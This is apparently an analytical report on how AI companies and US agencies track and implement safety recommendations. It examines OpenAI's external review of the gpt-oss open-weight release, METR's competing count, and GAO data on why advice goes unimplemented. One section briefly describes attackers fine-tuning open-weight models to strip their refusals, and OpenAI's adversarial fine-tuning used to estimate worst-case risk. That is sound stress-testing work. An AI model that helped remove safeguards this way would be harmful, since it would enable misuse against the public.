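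A company should also count its open recommendations separately, by age. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 782 GAO and inspector general recommendations that had been open for more than a year as of September 2024. That total does not distinguish a 13-month-old recommendation from a ten-year-old one. The department also listed 52 recommendations that had been closed during the year without being implemented, because it disagreed with them or they were no longer valid. Such closures reduce the backlog without any change being made, so a company should publish their number next to its count of open recommendations.

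### Windows that end with the decision

An AI company that used GAO's five-year window would now be reporting on advice from 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The executives who received that advice may have left, and the company has probably retired the models the advice was about.

With a long window, some failures would also count as successes. Suppose the company in the coding model example had ignored its reviewer, launched on 2 April with fine-tuning switched on for everyone, and started blocking unsafe versions in December. Under a five-year window, the recommendation would count as implemented. But the reviewer was trying to protect the public from April onward, and customers would have had eight months to strip out the model's refusals.

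For advice about a launch, the window should therefore close at launch. The company followed the advice if the action was in place by then. The same rule works for advice about continuing a training run or letting staff use a new model. When a recommendation has its own later deadline, as the retest did, the window should close on the original deadline, even if management has since agreed to a new one. Advice that isn't tied to a decision, such as a request to hire a second testing team, can have a standard window of 180 days.

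Launch dates move, so the company should use the actual date, not the planned one. If it postpones a launch to finish a recommended safeguard, it has followed the advice. Reviewers sometimes send recommendations the night before a launch, perhaps because they were slow or because they didn't see the model until that week. These recommendations should still count toward the rate, but the register should record how many days' notice each one gave. If the typical notice is two days, a low rate may reflect a rushed review process more than executives' unwillingness to follow advice.

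Suppose that all 60 recommendations in the invented register concerned launches, and that 27 of the 36 verified actions were in place on launch day. The rate at the time of decision is then 27 ÷ 60, or 45 percent, compared with 60 percent after 180 days. The company carried out the other nine after customers had the models. A board should see both rates, because late safeguards still have some value and the gap shows how often the company launches first and fixes problems later.

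### Figures to report together

No single rate is enough, and a company that can choose which one to publish will be tempted to choose the highest. It should commit to a fixed set in advance and publish all of it each time. For the invented company, a minimum set might look like this:

| Figure | Result |
|---|---|
| Recommendations by status after 180 days | 60 in total: 36 verified, 6 partial, 8 rejected, 10 open |
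| In place on the decision date | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| Implemented within 180 days | 36 of 60 (60%; interval 47 to 71%) |
| Critical ones implemented within 180 days | 4 of 12 (33%; interval 14 to 61%) |
| Time to implement half | 61 days for all; not reached for critical ones |
| All open recommendations, including newer ones | 24 in total: 14 under 180 days old, 10 older; the oldest is 350 days old |
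| Entries left out of the rates | 3 withdrawn, 2 overtaken by events, 1 logged late |

The counts matter more than the percentages because readers can use them to calculate any rate in this section and check the company's arithmetic. Readers can also use the last row to add the excluded entries back. If all six counted as failures, the company would have implemented 36 of 66 recommendations, or 55 percent, so the exclusions make little difference here. If the company had excluded 30 entries, counting them all as failures could have lowered the rate to 40 percent, and the board would have good reason to ask who had removed them.

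## How OpenAI and METR counted the advice on gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Before the release, three outside reviewers advised OpenAI on how it was testing the larger model for dangerous abilities. OpenAI later published a count of the recommendations it had acted on, which doesn't quite match the count that METR, one of the reviewers, published for its own recommendations.

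OpenAI asked the outside reviewers about its test methods, not about whether to release the model. A company could follow every recommendation of this kind and still ignore its own staff when they advise against a launch. The case is useful here mainly because outsiders can check a company's count of the advice against an adviser's.

### What the reviewers did

After OpenAI releases a model's weights, it can't add safeguards or withdraw access, and an attacker can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI therefore tried to find out how much harm a skilled attacker could do with gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained private versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared them with other models. The researchers wanted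 to know whether such a version could reach the "High" threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Few outsiders had the computing resources to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods instead. Besides METR, it chose SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, and Daniel Kang, who has studied how AI agents exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the data and methods, and could question the researchers for an hour.

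METR's recommendations went to those researchers and to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which normally advises OpenAI's leadership but here received advice itself. SAG reviewed the finished tests and concluded that even the modified versions of gpt-oss stayed below "High".

### Two counts of the same advice

OpenAI reported that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had labeled high urgency. So it acted on two of the other ten. If OpenAI had picked the 11 at random, a gap at least this large between urgent and less urgent advice would appear only about 3 percent of the time. OpenAI probably prioritized what the reviewers considered urgent, although several recommendations concerned the same test and so weren't independent decisions.

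METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and rated six as high urgency. It reported that OpenAI had counted nine of the 17 as incorporated. The model card has no breakdown by reviewer, so METR must have learned or worked out that figure some other way. METR's own table adds up to eight:

| Type of recommendation | High urgency, implemented | All, implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full abilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
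| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | none made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

By METR's count, OpenAI implemented 83 percent of METR's urgent recommendations and three of the other 11, or 27 percent. In both counts, OpenAI implemented a larger share of the urgent recommendations than of the rest. The overall rates are also close, at 50 percent for all reviewers' recommendations by OpenAI's count and 47 percent for METR's recommendations by METR's count.

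METR checked OpenAI's work by reading the published paper, which is better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, but it didn't rerun any tests. It was also fairly generous in its count. OpenAI listed a request to clarify its assumptions about attackers with few resources as implemented, even though it left estimates of their future costs for follow-up, and METR did the same. A register with one entry for each action would show the cost estimates as still open.

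METR may also have missed evidence in OpenAI's favor. It had asked for plots showing how biology and cybersecurity scores change when the model gets more computing time or more attempts, and noted that OpenAI had provided them for one evaluation. The paper by Wallace and colleagues also contains such plots for cybersecurity, as OpenAI had said. This didn't affect the count, because METR had already marked the item as implemented.

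### What counts as "High"

The gap between nine and eight almost certainly comes from one urgent recommendation, which OpenAI listed as implemented and METR classified as partially addressed. METR had asked OpenAI to give clear criteria for classifying a model as "High", and to explain its reasons for those criteria and for including ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures.

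The criteria can determine whether a model looks dangerous or safe. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. It would have qualified as "High" if that meant beating experts on any three of the four tests, but not if it meant all four. The choice of baseline matters too. On another biology test, every model in OpenAI's comparison beat 63 percent, the score of a strong individual expert, but none beat 80 percent, the score OpenAI got by taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

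OpenAI did part of what METR asked. It kept ProtocolQA and explained that the test measured an ability to detect errors, which its other tests could not measure. It also published an indicative threshold for a new troubleshooting test, but not a rule for combining the results. Wallace and colleagues describe the decision as "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more".

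METR raised the matter again after seeing the published paper. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning it had recorded them in advance. OpenAI didn't tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

METR had asked OpenAI for clear criteria, and an outsider still couldn't use what OpenAI published to work out whether a given set of results would count as "High". METR's label is therefore the more accurate one. There is a reasonable case for using judgment, because the tests only approximate what an attacker would have to do, and a fixed formula could miss a danger that an expert would notice. METR hadn't asked OpenAI to give up judgment, and it suggested a compromise in which a company could update its thresholds regularly, as long as it shared them with the public or outside reviewers before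 running the tests.

If partial work counts as not implemented, OpenAI's overall figure falls from 11 of 22 to 10 (45 percent), and its figure for urgent advice falls from 9 of 12 to 8 (67 percent).

### Twelve urgent recommendations where eleven should fit

OpenAI's count of 12 urgent recommendations has another problem. METR rated 11 of its 17 recommendations as less than high urgency. If each of those 11 is a separate entry among OpenAI's 22, at most 11 entries could be urgent. The PDF and web versions of the model card have the same figures, so the mismatch isn't a typing error in one of them.

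OpenAI must have relabeled, merged or left out at least one of METR's 11 less urgent items, unless one of the published numbers is wrong. Splitting an urgent recommendation in two wouldn't explain the difference, because those 11 items would still make up half of the 22 entries.

Two explanations fit every published figure:

- **Relabeling.** OpenAI counted one of METR's less urgent recommendations, which it had adopted, as urgent. SecureBio and Kang then made five recommendations, all urgent, and OpenAI adopted two.
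- **Merging.** OpenAI combined two of METR's less urgent recommendations, both adopted, into one entry. SecureBio and Kang then made six recommendations, all urgent, and OpenAI adopted three.

The effect on the rates is small. With METR's original labels and five recommendations from the other reviewers, OpenAI would have acted on eight of 11 urgent recommendations, or 73 percent instead of 75. There is no sign that OpenAI was trying to improve its score. Still, a reader should be able to find out which explanation is right, most obviously in Appendix 2 of the model card, where OpenAI describes its responses.

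### What Appendix 2 leaves out

OpenAI says it implemented 11 recommendations, but the appendix lists only ten. It may have merged two of them. One item, for example, covers text-only versions of a virology test and a separate run on the final version of a question set.

One piece of advice seems to appear in both the implemented and the not-adopted lists. OpenAI lists better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or choose the best of several attempts, as implemented because it tried one such method in its cybersecurity tests. It lists a recommendation to use a similar method in all its evaluations as not adopted, explaining that it had done some of this work elsewhere and expected little benefit from more. Both entries are correct if two reviewers made separate requests, but OpenAI doesn't name the reviewer behind any item, so readers can't tell whether it instead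 counted one reviewer's single request as both a success and a failure.

The appendix gives reasons for refusing only three recommendations, all of them urgent, and omits the other eight that were refused. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company "provided rationales for those we did not adopt". METR confirms that it received reasons for its own recommendations, so OpenAI may have explained every refusal privately. But METR's post describes only its six urgent recommendations, so the public doesn't know what the eight omitted recommendations were.

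One of the three explained refusals shows why adopting every recommendation would have been a strange goal. A reviewer urged OpenAI to remove ProtocolQA from its thresholds because the test covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. METR wanted OpenAI to check the test's results more thoroughly and train the model on more similar material. Removing ProtocolQA would have made much of METR's advice about it irrelevant. OpenAI kept the test, which it said provided a unique safety signal, and added a new one of the same kind. When advisers disagree, a register should link the conflicting entries so that readers don't mistake a choice between them for neglect.

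OpenAI could have avoided most of these puzzles by publishing a table with a row for each of the 22 recommendations. It could have withheld sensitive details and still shown which items it had merged or relabeled.

### Only advice that fit into 14 business days

OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Under its guidelines, a recommendation was in scope if it:

- would help draw out the model's dangerous abilities or add evaluations
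- was relevant to catastrophic risk
- could be implemented within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain

An earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed recommendations about safeguards, which may be why METR made one.

The time limit tends to raise the uptake rate because it rules out the most demanding advice before anyone counts it. Suppose it kept the reviewers from making eight larger recommendations, such as a months-long laboratory trial, all of which OpenAI would have refused. If the reviewers had made them, the rate would have been 11 of 30, or 37 percent. Nobody recorded the recommendations that the reviewers left out, so the real number could be zero or 50.

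The reviewers also had to accept OpenAI's description of the attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then releases the new weights for others to build on. This case was outside the review's scope, so a recommendation to test for it could not have lowered the rate.

Such a limit makes some practical sense, because advice that takes six months to follow is of little use to a team about to release a model, and OpenAI could not have kept postponing the release. But the time available depended on when OpenAI brought in the reviewers. If it had asked them before training began, they could have recommended work that takes longer without delaying the release. A company that publishes an uptake rate should publish the scope rules beside it.

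The same limit makes the refusals harder to excuse, because OpenAI turned down half of the 22 recommendations, each of which was supposed to be feasible in under three working weeks. Some may have needed longer, and doing all 22 would have taken longer than doing any one. It would help to know how many of the eight unexplained refusals were for lack of time and how many were because OpenAI thought the advice was wrong.

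### Who approved METR's account

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to submit its post to OpenAI for review and approval. METR says this process led to one material edit but didn't change its conclusions. Its discussion of how OpenAI responded to the request for clear "High" criteria had originally compared the published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison.

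The edit therefore removed evidence about the item on which the two counts differ. Comparing drafts could have shown whether OpenAI had made its criteria clearer or vaguer after receiving the advice. METR did at least disclose the edit, and OpenAI approved a post that criticized the company for not publishing the criteria, so the approval process allowed some disagreement.

These terms weren't unusual for OpenAI. The contract excerpts it published in November 2025 require outside testers to get written approval before they publish, and treat the testers' work product as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about their safety practices, that it has the final say over which parts of a tester's report go into its system cards, the documents it publishes about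 new models. It also said it shows testers any summary of their findings before publishing it.

A company could get some of the benefit of a competing count by letting its internal safety team send the board its own table, unedited by the executives who received the advice.

### No similar count since

No AI company appears to have published a comparable count since August 2025, although OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it hoped to use methodology reviews more widely. METR (2026) reviewed paired versions of Anthropic's risk reports, before and after expected changes, but did not count how many of METR's recommendations Anthropic followed.

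METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, begins by telling readers how much the redactions matter. METR states that the companies withheld nothing further that was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. A reviewer who publishes an uptake count could add a similar statement about any recommendations or responses the company asked it to leave out.

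## Which recommendations go unimplemented, and why

OpenAI gave public reasons for only three of the gpt-oss recommendations that it didn't adopt. Governments have a longer record, because the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has decades of data on what agencies did with its advice. These data are good evidence of which recommendations weren't implemented but usually contain little about why. To learn the reasons, researchers tend to survey auditors or officials, and the answers are opinions from people with a stake in the matter.

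### How agencies compare

In letters to agency heads between May and September 2026, GAO reported how many of its five-year-old recommendations each agency had implemented:

| Agency | Implemented | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 100% | GAO, 25 June |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 94% | GAO, 15 June |
| Veterans Affairs | 88% | GAO, 15 May |
| Homeland Security | 86% | GAO, 20 July |
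| State | 84% | GAO, 1 September |
| *Whole government* | *77%* | |
| Energy | 73% | GAO, 2 July |
| NASA | 72% | GAO, 12 August |
| Internal Revenue Service | 72% | GAO, 24 June |
| Defense | 67% | GAO, 28 July |
| Office of Management and Budget | 50% | GAO, 4 August |
| Office of Personnel Management | 44% | GAO, 22 July |

Agency size doesn't explain the order. Defense is the largest department and has a low rate, but Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security are also very large and do better than average. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), at the bottom, had only 69 open recommendations. OPM and OMB both set rules for the rest of the government, OPM on staffing and OMB on budgets, so carrying out much of the advice they receive probably depends on other agencies' cooperation.

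The letters give percentages but not the number of recommendations. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had received only ten in the relevant year and implemented them all, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 72 to 100 percent, which includes the government average. Despite its perfect score, the commission also has a poor record on harder recommendations. GAO had given priority status to 11 of the commission's 26 open recommendations, and the commission had implemented no priority recommendations since the previous letter, in May 2025.

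### How subjects compare

In the largest study of GAO's records, the consulting firm Deloitte used software to analyze the text of more than 40,000 recommendations dating back to 1983. Agencies had implemented 81 percent of them, according to Government Executive's *Agencies Actually Pay Attention to Most GAO Recommendations* (2015). The rate was 91 percent for information security and 87 percent each for information technology, education and equal opportunity. Recommendations about data, health care and transportation had lower rates, as did those that spanned several agencies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congressional watchdog’s recommendations usually followed, Deloitte says*.

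Agencies have implemented 84 percent of the cybersecurity recommendations GAO has made since 2010, which suggests that they still follow most security advice. One plausible reason is that a security recommendation often requires only one office to fix one system, and an auditor can test the fix. Deloitte's categories are too broad to confirm this.

Advice on the COVID-19 pandemic fared worse. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report 2025* (2026) counts 484 such recommendations since 2020, of which Congress and agencies had implemented "over half" by March 2025. Some of the recommendations were less than five years old, so this isn't a five-year rate. Still, few subjects have had more public attention, and Congress and agencies did not carry out most of the remaining advice before the emergency ended.

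The overall implementation rate Deloitte found for GAO recommendations was fairly steady. It ranged from 76 percent in 1992 to 86 percent in 2001, and was about 78 percent in 2008, the last year for which Deloitte thought agencies had had enough time to act. FEDweek quotes Deloitte's suggestion that the rate may be steady because GAO sometimes issues recommendations "that it believes agencies are likely to implement". If so, the records understate how much a recommendation's difficulty affects whether agencies implement it, because GAO's auditors never issued some of the hardest ones.

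Deloitte could not tell whether agencies neglect serious advice more than trivial advice. William Eggers, one of the analysts, said in Lincoln Network's *How Can Congress Improve GAO's Performance?* (2021) that GAO's method lacked a "criticality" score to separate major items from "nice-to-have" ones. Some of the neglected advice was serious. The Washington Examiner searched unimplemented recommendations itself and found a 1996 GAO report that identified domestic airliners as possible future targets for terrorists.

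### More delay than refusal

GAO has usually left a recommendation open when an agency hasn't implemented it. It made 1,122 recommendations about the Defense Department from 2014 to 2017. When it reported on them to Congress, 53 percent were still open and it had closed about 6 percent as not implemented, according to FEDweek. The newer recommendations were less likely to be finished, which fits GAO's explanation that the work takes time.

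Time can't fully explain why recommendations stay open, because "open" also covers those that an agency has refused and GAO still considers valid. Agencies are supposed to publish their reasons for refusing, but these often lack detail. In fiscal year 2025, 26 recommendations to the Department of Health and Human Services closed without action. HHS says that it either disagreed with them or that time, program changes or new OMB guidance had made them invalid, and readers have to go through the entries to find out how often it disagreed. The Department of Agriculture explained even less. POGO found that its 75-page report gave no detailed justifications for the recommendations it was rejecting and no details of how it was carrying out the ones it had accepted.

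To learn why its internal safety recommendations go unimplemented, an AI company should record a reason whenever it refuses one or misses a deadline for it. The record should distinguish between disagreement, cost, lack of staff, and recommendations that no longer serve a purpose.

### What Congress leaves undone

Congress can ignore GAO's advice more freely than any agency can. Of the 277 open recommendations to Congress in GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026), 154 were more than five years old in April 2026. A year earlier, 272 were open. Congress fully addressed 11 between the two annual reports, equal to about 4 percent of the earlier total.

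The oldest dates from 2001, when GAO suggested that Congress consider commissioning a panel to analyze other ways of organizing federal food safety oversight, which is split among agencies. A panel would cost very little, so cost can't explain the delay of almost 25 years. The wording may be part of the problem, since Congress could "consider" a panel without ever appointing one. The agencies and committees that now share the work might also lose some of it in a reorganization, which gives them little reason to want the analysis.

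In other cases money clearly matters because people outside the government would lose it. In four reports between 2012 and 2017, GAO recommended ways for Congress to spend less on crop insurance, mostly by reducing farmers' subsidies. It estimated that three of the four could save $1 billion or more each. All four are still open, and GAO found no bill in the current Congress that would address any of them. Farmers and insurance companies would lose the money that the Treasury saved, so they have a strong reason to object to their representatives. An internal safety recommendation can have the same problem. The public may gain from a delayed launch, but the product team bears the loss and takes part in the decision.

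Old recommendations sometimes still lead to action. In January 2008, GAO recommended closer attention to the cost of Medicaid demonstrations, which let states test changes to the health program for people on low incomes. Congress acted in July 2025, more than 17 years later. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the change could save more than $3 billion over ten years.

### Work that several units have to share

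Deloitte's analysts found that problems were hard to fix when they involved several agencies or many parts of one agency's work. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2025) provides a rare comparison within a single subject. It covers 114 recommendations about a 2010 law that requires agencies and OMB to set performance goals and report on them. GAO addressed 53 to individual agencies, which implemented 51 (96 percent), and 61 to OMB, which fully implemented 43 (70 percent). Of the 18 that OMB has not fully implemented, 15 concern issues that involve more than one agency.

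This evidence that shared work goes undone has two weaknesses. Eleven of the 18 are about one project, a complete public inventory of federal programs. Counting those 11 as one unfinished item would raise OMB's rate to 84 percent. GAO also doesn't say how many of the 43 finished recommendations required agencies to work together. Perhaps most of them did, since OMB's job is to coordinate agencies. In that case, something about OMB might explain its low rate better than the kind of work does.

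The inventory illustrates the difficulty. OMB has to publish it, but agencies have to identify their own programs and supply spending and performance information, so any of them can delay it. The law has required the inventory since 2010, but GAO found in March 2026 that OMB's version still lacked information the law requires, according to Government Executive.

Timing caused some of the other failures. In August 2022, OMB chose seven government-wide goals to run until early 2025. Eight months later, in April 2023, GAO pointed out that the law also required goals for information technology and federal property, which OMB had left out. OMB didn't add them, and its next opportunity was the new set of goals due in February 2026, almost three years after GAO's advice. OMB told GAO in September 2025 that it was working on this. A reviewer who sees an AI model the week before its release faces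 much the same problem.

### Vague advice and expensive advice

Auditors widely believe that specific, convincing recommendations are more likely to be implemented. GAO wrote in its 1991 guide that an unconvincing recommendation "won't be implemented". In 2014, GAO said agencies were willing to act on its recommendations because of its own auditing standards, careful methods and reliable data.

These are experienced auditors' judgments about their own work, and neither document tests them against the agencies' record. A test would have to compare specific and vague recommendations on equally hard problems. Easy problems lend themselves to specific advice, so a simple comparison would mistake the effect of easier problems for an effect of specific wording. Eggers suggested that GAO write more specific roadmaps for data problems and for work involving several agencies, the areas where agencies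 do worst. The proposal was sensible, but Deloitte had not shown that it would work.

GAO records the savings from a recommendation far more often than the cost of carrying it out, so its data can't show whether agencies are less likely to implement expensive recommendations. An AI company could collect this information with little effort by asking whoever receives a recommendation to include in their response an estimate of the staff time, computing power and days of delay it would involve.

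### Empty posts and stretched staff

A recommendation needs someone with the authority to carry it out, and in the US government that person is often missing. *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2025) examines posts that the president fills with the Senate's consent. On average, the post closest to each agency had no confirmed holder for 18 of the 42 months between January 2017 and June 2020.

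In 2020 the researchers surveyed political appointees and senior career managers, who rated how well agencies they knew carried out their missions. About 9 percent of the 16,232 people they approached completed the survey. The researchers combined 4,555 ratings into a performance score for each agency, which did not measure whether the agency implemented GAO's recommendations. They then compared the scores with the length of vacancies at 125 agencies, allowing for differences in structure, staff skills, political leaning and the president's priorities.

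An agency's score was 0.14 to 0.17 points lower, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, for each year that a post was vacant. An agency without a confirmed leader for the whole period scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower. The damage came mostly in the early months and faded in very long vacancies, perhaps because people stopped waiting for a new leader and got on with the work. Republicans and Democrats broadly agreed on which agencies performed well, so partisanship probably doesn't explain the result.

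The study can't prove that vacancies cause poor performance. Without the adjustments, the correlation was weak, at −0.11, and the raters may have marked an agency down because they knew it had no leader. But Richardson and colleagues describe why temporary leaders have trouble carrying out long projects, and their explanation would apply directly to recommendations. OPM processed federal workers' retirement claims by hand, and they piled up. Automating the work would take years and the cooperation of hundreds of agencies. Kathleen McGettigan, a career official who ran OPM for about five months in 2021, could not expect to see such a project through, and her staff had good reason not to start one that the next director might drop.

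OPM has had nine heads since 2015, was among the lowest-rated agencies in the survey, and has the lowest implementation rate in GAO's letters. This suggests that turnover may hinder implementation, but OPM is only one agency, and its work depends heavily on others. Turnover alone may not be the problem, because among agencies with equally long vacancies, those with more leaders scored slightly higher.

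The researchers also found that agencies with more skilled staff performed better, which fits the common complaint that managers lack the people to act on advice. However, both measures came from surveys, so a respondent who admires an agency may rate both its staff and its results highly.

### Whether follow-up and publicity help

Auditors tend to think that persistence helps get their recommendations adopted. In *Determinants of auditee adoption of audit recommendations*, Kwamena Aikins (2012) surveyed executives who ran local governments' internal audits to find out what led managers to adopt audit recommendations. Adoption was associated with auditors' professional qualifications, their diligence and their relations with the managers they audited. It was also associated with documenting and tracking recommendations, and with follow-up audits to check that managers had carried out their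 plans.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to the situation of an internal safety team, because the auditors worked for the organizations they audited. But it relies on the auditors' own account, and everything on the list is something auditors do. Managers, if surveyed, might have listed bad recommendations and missing budgets.

Federal News Network's *Dodaro* (2015) reported that Deloitte credited GAO's consistent success to continued oversight, since GAO goes back to an agency before it marks a recommendation as complete. But Deloitte also found that agencies didn't become more likely to act when GAO examined the same area repeatedly. An agency seemed no more likely to implement a recommendation on information systems if it received 500 of them than if it received 100.

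Both results can be true, because Aikins's auditors went back to check on a particular promise, while Deloitte counted how much advice agencies received on a topic. GAO also returns most often to problems that agencies have failed to fix, which would make repeated attention look useless even if it helped. And because GAO follows up on all its recommendations, its records contain no group without follow-up for comparison. A company could create a comparison by randomly assigning minor recommendations to monthly or quarterly reminders, then comparing implementation rates after 180 days. Serious recommendations should stay out of the experiment and still get regular reminders.

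The effect of pressure from legislators is similarly hard to judge. Deloitte found that recommendations mentioning high-ranking officials or Congress, especially its appropriations committees, were among the least likely to succeed. GAO probably mentions such powerful people when a problem needs new money, a change in the law or a decision that nobody lower down can make, so the finding doesn't show that involving them backfires.

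Legislation can lead GAO to close a recommendation. In April 2023, GAO recommended that OMB report publicly on its government-wide goals at the end of each four-year period. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2024, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented in April 2025 because of the new law. Closing it then was generous, since the law only required OMB to report, and OMB had been slow to meet its other legal duties on the same subject. Most proposals do not become law. Bills introduced since 2023 would have fully or partly addressed 103 of the 277 recommendations to Congress that are still open.

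The effect of publicity is also hard to study. Deloitte's analysts found that high-profile issues were difficult to resolve, but issues often attract attention because they are difficult. None of this evidence can show what would have happened to the same recommendation had it stayed private, as an AI company's safety advice usually does.

### Ethics staff in technology companies

Research inside technology companies consists mostly of interviews and surveys, and it predates the formal chains of safety advice that OpenAI and its competitors later adopted. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues, 2023) describes three main obstacles, based on interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. Companies organized their work around product launches, so ethics work was hard to prioritize. Managers rewarded results they could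 measure, and ethical improvements were hard to measure. Frequent reorganizations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. Raising a concern could also be a personal risk, especially for people from marginalized groups.

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and colleagues, 2023) reports the ethical concerns of 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees who worked on software in many kinds of organizations, not just as ethics specialists. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether an industry should exist. Many had recognized a problem but lacked the power to fix it. Job insecurity and their employers' incentives limited how hard they could push.

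Neither study counted recommendations or checked what the companies did with them, so neither shows how often recommendations go unimplemented. People who feel ignored may also remember their defeats better than their successes. But the accounts agree with press reports from the same year about ethics staff at Google and Microsoft.

Auditors strongly recommend persistence, but it is much riskier for a company insider than for the auditors in the government research. GAO's auditors can press an agency for years without risking their jobs, because the agency doesn't employ them. An ethics specialist who keeps raising the same objection may be arguing with the person who decides on their promotion.

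### What probably carries over to AI companies

We have no records from AI companies, so we infer what follows from agencies, legislatures and older interviews, and some of it may be wrong.

Advice that would delay a launch is probably at high risk of going unimplemented. Ali and colleagues' interviews are the best evidence for this, since government agencies have no close equivalent of a launch date. The rules for the gpt-oss review also support it, because they excluded anything that would take longer than 14 business days. But OpenAI's training pause and its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra show that companies will sometimes accept a delay. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other times their staff asked for one.

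Advice to delay a launch takes less work to follow than other advice. A single executive can postpone a launch with an email, while a new safeguard might take three teams a month. When a company doesn't follow advice to delay, its register should therefore show a clear rejection and name the person who made it. If the register shows that the company accepted the advice but the launch went ahead on time, someone probably recorded the response incorrectly.

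Recommendations that involve several teams are more likely to go unimplemented without anyone noticing. Suppose a reviewer asks for a system that detects customers using a coding model to write malware and suspends their accounts. Researchers have to build the detector, engineers have to run it, and the customer support team has to handle appeals. Each team could accept its part and wait for the others. Tracking each team's work in a separate entry would show who is late, but these entries should link to a single entry for the whole system, with one person responsible for it. Otherwise the company could finish two of the three parts and report an implementation rate of 67 percent, even though the safeguard doesn't work.

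This risk may be smaller in a company than in the government. Federal agencies have their own budgets, legal duties and congressional committees, whereas an AI company's chief executive can order every team to cooperate, but might not spend time doing so.

Recommendations with no owner are the third kind that seem likely to stall. The research on vacancies and the interviews about reorganizations support this indirectly. AI companies restructure often, and a temporary head of security may avoid starting a year-long project for the same reasons as an acting agency head. Assigning each recommendation to a post as well as a person helps only if somebody holds the post. The register should flag every open recommendation assigned to someone who has left or is serving temporarily.

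Companies may implement security recommendations relatively often, as governments do. A company loses valuable property if someone steals its model weights, so it has a stronger commercial reason to act on warnings about theft than on warnings about harm to people outside the company.

A company can test these guesses on its own records by noting, for every recommendation, how many teams it needs, whether its owner is in place and how many days of delay it would cause. The comparison needs some care. Take the invented register of 60 recommendations from the section on uptake rates, and suppose that 20 of them needed more than one team:

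| | Critical | Less serious | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team | 1 of 2 | 27 of 38 (71%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Several teams | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The company implemented 70 percent of the recommendations for one team and 40 percent of those shared by several. Half of the shared recommendations were critical, and the company implements critical recommendations less often. Among less serious recommendations, the gap falls from 30 percentage points to 21. Even that could be chance, because the company implemented five of only ten less serious shared recommendations, and the confidence interval for that rate runs from 24 to 76 percent. With so few cases, the company would learn more by asking the owners of the 12 unfinished shared recommendations why each one is unfinished.

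## Telling whether the advice changed the decision

Even when a checker verifies that a company implemented a recommendation, the company might have done the same thing without the advice. Auditors face this problem whenever they take credit for an improvement. Under GAO's 1991 guide, auditors can report an accomplishment only if the audited agency took the recommended action or an acceptable alternative, and implementing the recommendation "caused or significantly influenced the benefits achieved".

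The second condition is that the action led to the benefit. If an agency tightens its controls on contractors and fraud falls, GAO has to ask whether the controls were the reason. This condition doesn't test whether the advice led to the action, because an agency that had ordered the new controls before the auditors arrived could also meet it. GAO asks separately which improvements came about "as a result of audit work". An AI company should start with that question, because it can usually be answered from a few weeks' records, while learning whether a safeguard prevented harm can take years.

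### High uptake without influence, and the reverse

Advisers can reach a high uptake rate without influencing any decisions, even if nobody pads the register. A reviewer who hasn't seen the latest product plan may ask in good faith for monitoring that the engineers built last month. Reviewers and product managers also read the same test results and often draw the same conclusion independently. GAO's guide encourages auditors to acknowledge any fix that is already complete or under way, because this makes a report more balanced and convincing. Acknowledging the fix also makes it harder for auditors to take credit for it.

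A committee can have a lot of influence even when its uptake rate is low. Suppose a product manager wants a chatbot to imitate real people's voices. The safety committee fought a similar feature for two months last year, so the manager drops this one, the riskiest in the plan, before the committee sees it. The committee reviews what remains and makes two requests, and the manager rejects both. The uptake rate is zero, even though the manager dropped a feature to avoid the committee's objection. Such a committee may have a low rate because managers deal with the objections they take seriously before the review, leaving only the ones they are willing to fight.

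### Comparing the plan with the decision

To estimate influence, the keeper of the register first needs management's plan from before the advice, which the register already has a field for. The plan should cover everything the advice might affect, such as the launch date, the customers, the features and the safeguards. After the decision, the keeper records the same items again, using what the company released and not what people agreed to in a meeting. The keeper then classifies the difference:

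| Difference | What changed |
|---|---|
| None | The company went ahead as planned |
| Wording | The company changed what it told users or wrote in a report, but not the product |
| Added safeguard | The company added a protection, such as monitoring or a block |
| Narrower release | Fewer people got the model, or it had fewer features |
| Delay | The company released the model later than planned |
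| Cancellation | The company dropped the release |

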